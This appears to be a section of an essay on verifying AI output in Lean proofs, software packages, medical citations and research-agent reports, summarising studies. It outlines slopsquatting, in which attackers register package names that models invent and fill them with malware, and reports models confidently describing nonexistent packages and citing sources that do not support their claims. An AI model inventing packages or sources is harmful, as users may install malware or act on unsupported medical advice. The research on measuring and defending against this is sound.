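Computers can answer the last three, but the first needs a person. Xena shows how easily it can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The post gives a two-line Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because compiling checks only that a statement is well formed.

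No proof of that false statement would compile, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally limited n to 3, a case mathematicians proved long ago, Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis is short enough to inspect. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints Mathlib's version, which in ordinary notation reads:

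for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2(n + 1) for every natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The condition on n leaves out the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean every function must have a value everywhere. A number theorist can check all this in minutes.

Other statements are much harder to inspect. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the theorem's statement. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on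 the list. The author thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

That is better evidence than it may sound. If the code had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would still be true but weaker, and the proof checker would still accept it.

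People can also misread what a Lean file covers. OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its October 2026 mathematics papers. In about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would wrongly think the proof of the conjecture had been checked. Similarly, a real case cited in a brief may support a narrower point than the lawyer makes.

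Dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann hypothesis and got the same exported proof. Two independent programs confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Sutherland confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't quietly assume its own conclusion. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the export, which protects against a bug in any one of them. Lean itself has had a bug that could have let a false proof through.

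The checking took little computing power for a proof of this size. One checker took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, with about 50 gigabytes of memory, and another took 28 minutes on 80 threads. Compiling the code takes more computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

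Some of the Riemann checks failed at first for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one of its constructions, and a third program reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files. All five passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Recording these failures as rejections would have been the same mistake as concluding that a paper doesn't exist because a server was busy.

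Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's software helped check a proof found with Anthropic's AI. This conflict of interest would be serious in most fields, but it matters little here because anyone with a large enough computer can download the export and repeat the check with a program Anthropic did not write.

### Software packages

Programmers usually install packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in a registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist, much as they invent court cases.

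The standard study of the problem is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code to answer programming questions, some from the website Stack Overflow and others based on descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from the installation commands and asked each model which packages its code needed. They compared these names with lists from the two registries.

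The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The models invented 205,474 different names. When the researchers reran 500 of the prompts ten times each, 43% of the invented names reappeared in all ten runs and 39% in none.

An invented software package is easier to notice than an invented court case, because the installation command fails and the programmer gets an error message without having to check anything. An invented package is dangerous if somebody has registered its name, because the installation can then succeed.

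Anyone with an email address can do that, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the package names they invent, and publish malicious packages under those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. A programmer who then follows the model's advice gets no error, because the package now exists. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out that the simplest defence, a registry lookup, catches only invented names that nobody has registered.

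Bar Lanyado showed that the attack could work. Models kept suggesting "huggingface-cli", the wrong name for a package, so Lanyado published a harmless package under that name. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems may account for some of those downloads, but a malicious version could still have reached many people.

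*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the measurement with Spracklen's prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of its package names. The best commercial model in the older study had a rate of 3.59%, so the leading models seem to have improved little, while the open-weight model tested had caught up with the others. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, and an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' products.

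The comparison over time is shaky because the two studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues avoided taking names from import statements, since a package and the module it provides can have different names. Python programmers, for example, install "PyYAML" but import "yaml". Churilov used import statements, and earlier versions of the paper counted many correct imports as invented packages. The corrected version of November 2026 lowers every model's rate by about a fifth.

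*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures a similar mistake. The eight models tested, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Wrongly counting modules that come with Python as packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%. As with İlter's phantom citations, the checker's errors can be mistaken for the model's.

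Churilov's corrected version also counts a package name as absent only if two different lookup methods find nothing, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It checks whether the package existed when the model named it, because a name invented in April may belong to a real package by November.

About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 invented package names had been registered. At least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

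Churilov had accidentally left an earlier, longer version of the list of shared names online during those months, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names helps attackers. Published names were registered no more often than comparable unpublished ones, but the groups were small, and the study could reliably have detected only a rise in the registration rate from about 1% to more than 10%.

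Developers can build the lookup into the model, as GopherCite's did with quotations. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a method that monitors package names as the model writes, to eliminate invented ones. In the test with eight models, letting the models look things up cut the share of invented packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Neither method would stop a model from recommending a malicious package that is in the registry.

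A programmer can't rely on the model's explanation either. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user in a hurry asks for help with an npm package that doesn't exist. Sixteen of 17 models responded as if it did, and one supplied installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. The model with the lowest error rate in the study failed on another request, for a nonexistent package that cleans up user-submitted text. It attributed the package to Microsoft, which would discourage a reader from looking it up.

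Somebody therefore has to judge whether a real package is trustworthy and does what the program needs. Software can help by checking how many people maintain the package, how often others download it and whether its name resembles a popular one. These are only clues, and a good new package may look much like a bad one.

A lawyer who invents a case can't add it to the *Federal Supplement*, but a stranger can make an invented software package real in minutes by registering its name. A package registry therefore stops being an independent record once somebody has a reason to tamper with it.

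### Medicine

Checking that a link works is easy, but a patient needs to know whether the linked page supports the advice. A Stanford group that included Kevin Wu, Eric Wu, Daniel Ho and James Zou built SourceCheckup to test this. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reported early results more than a year before the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

SourceCheckup generates medical questions from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors), and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. It then asks a language model each question and requests sources. Another model, GPT-4, splits the answer into separate statements and judges whether the sources support each one. Tests of five models on 1,200 questions produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

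Four of the five models often gave web addresses that did not work. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering, did not have this problem. But up to 30% of its statements were not supported by any source it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported; it was then a new model.

Unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers, since more than half of the answers were fully supported. If the 30% of statements that were unsupported had been scattered at random, only about a third of answers with three statements would have been fully supported, and fewer of the longer ones. Support also varied greatly with the source of the question, and only 30% of the searching model's answers to questions based on Reddit were fully supported. People without medical training, who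 are least able to spot a mistake, may therefore get the worst-supported answers.

In one answer, the model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The page it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less of it. The citation would have passed both a check that the page existed and a check that it was about defibrillators.

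To test the automatic judge, the group had doctors review hundreds of statements with their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the model because a consensus cancels out some individual doctors' errors. A competent judge will therefore usually agree with the consensus more often than with any one doctor. A fairer test would compare each doctor with the consensus of the others.

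SourceCheckup is also lenient in that it passes a statement if any source in the answer supports it. A statement can therefore pass even if a reader who follows the link beside it finds nothing relevant.

The models it tested are long out of date, and later work casts doubt on one of its more hopeful findings, that searching the web gets rid of bad addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested three newer models with web search on questions from 32 fields, and medicine was among the worst. On medical questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links did not work, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. The medical figures were 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

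*When fluency outpaces provenance* considers not only whether a source supports a claim but also whether it is adequate for the reader and their purpose. A page may say exactly what the answer says and still be out of date, or describe adults when the patient is a child. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* addresses part of this by grading the quality of each source separately from its support for the claim. Two reviewers did the grading, independently at first. A program could look up a guideline's date, but a doctor still has to decide whether the guideline applies to the patient.

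### Research reports

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web many times and write long reports with links. The reports range from finance to theology, so no single database covers what they cite. A citation can fail because the link is dead, the page is on another subject, or the page is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim.

A dead link may be invented, or it may have led to a real page that has since disappeared. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites earlier research in which more than 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer worked. To separate vanished pages from invented ones, the paper looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and counts the address as hallucinated if the archive has no copy.

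Across ten models and agents, 5% to 18% of links were dead, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy. Google's research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's agent had 10.1% dead links, but about two-thirds of those pages had once existed. A fresher search index would prevent many of OpenAI's dead links but few of Google's.

The paper calls its rates of invented links conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive has never saved some real pages, and the method counts those as invented when they go offline. Other choices, such as leaving out pages that block automated visitors, push the rates down, so the net effect is hard to know.

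A simple tool, written for the paper in 83 lines of code, let three models find and replace most of their own dead links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block programs. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did much worse. It ran the check, then proposed the same bad links again.

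Fixing a citation's link does not make the source support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for all three kinds of failure. Each model used web search to answer research questions from a pool of 130. A program extracted every citation, along with the sentences it seemed to cover, and tried to open the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in those sentences.

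The table below divides each model's citations by the first test they failed. It assumes that the three tests covered the same citations and that any citation that passed a later test would have passed the earlier ones.

| Model | Dead link | Page on another subject | Right subject, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 3% | 19% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 13% | 30% | 54% |
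| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 13% | 32% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 6% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1% | 12% | 49% | 39% |

Unsupported claims are the most common failure for every model in the table. About half of GPT-5.4's citations did not support the claim, but a reader who clicked on a few of the links would find working pages about the right subject and might reasonably trust the rest.

When Onweller and colleagues let two of the models search more, raising the limit on tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

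The method probably overstates how many claims lack support. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that are the model's own commentary. It also judges each citation separately. If a sentence has two sources and each supports half of it, both citations may fail, whereas SourceCheckup required only one of a statement's sources to support it. The group, from the accounting firm PwC, adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but did not report how often it agreed with people.

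These problems could account for some of the unsupported claims, but they don't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better than GPT-5 Mini under the same rules, or why support fell as the models searched more. All of these models now have successors, so the exact percentages matter less than which task was harder. The models were still failing at the task that requires reading, even though they had nearly solved the one that a program can check without judgement.

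### How the fields compare

Citation checking shares features with both the software and medical examples. Checking that a cited source exists takes about as little effort as looking up a software package, and the record used for the check is harder to tamper with, at least in law. Checking that the source supports the claim relies on a model's reading of the text, as SourceCheckup does.

| Field | Record used | Cost of a check | What passing proves | Main remaining error |
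| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | Lean's axioms and Mathlib's definitions | Minutes on a large computer, plus an expert's time to read the statement | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement is not the theorem people had in mind |
| Software packages | PyPI or npm | A web request for each name | Somebody has published a package under that name | The package is malicious or unsuitable |
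| Citation checking (existence) | Case databases and scholarly indexes | Seconds for each paper, plus a person's time on each flag | A source matching the citation exists | The source does not support the claim |
| Medicine | The pages that the answer cites | A model's judgement on each statement, with doctors reviewing a sample | A model found support in at least one source | The model misjudged the source, or the source does not suit the patient |
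| Research reports | The live web and an archive of it | A web request for each link and a model's judgement on each claim | The page opens and, in a model's judgement, supports the claim | The model misjudged the page, or the page is wrong |
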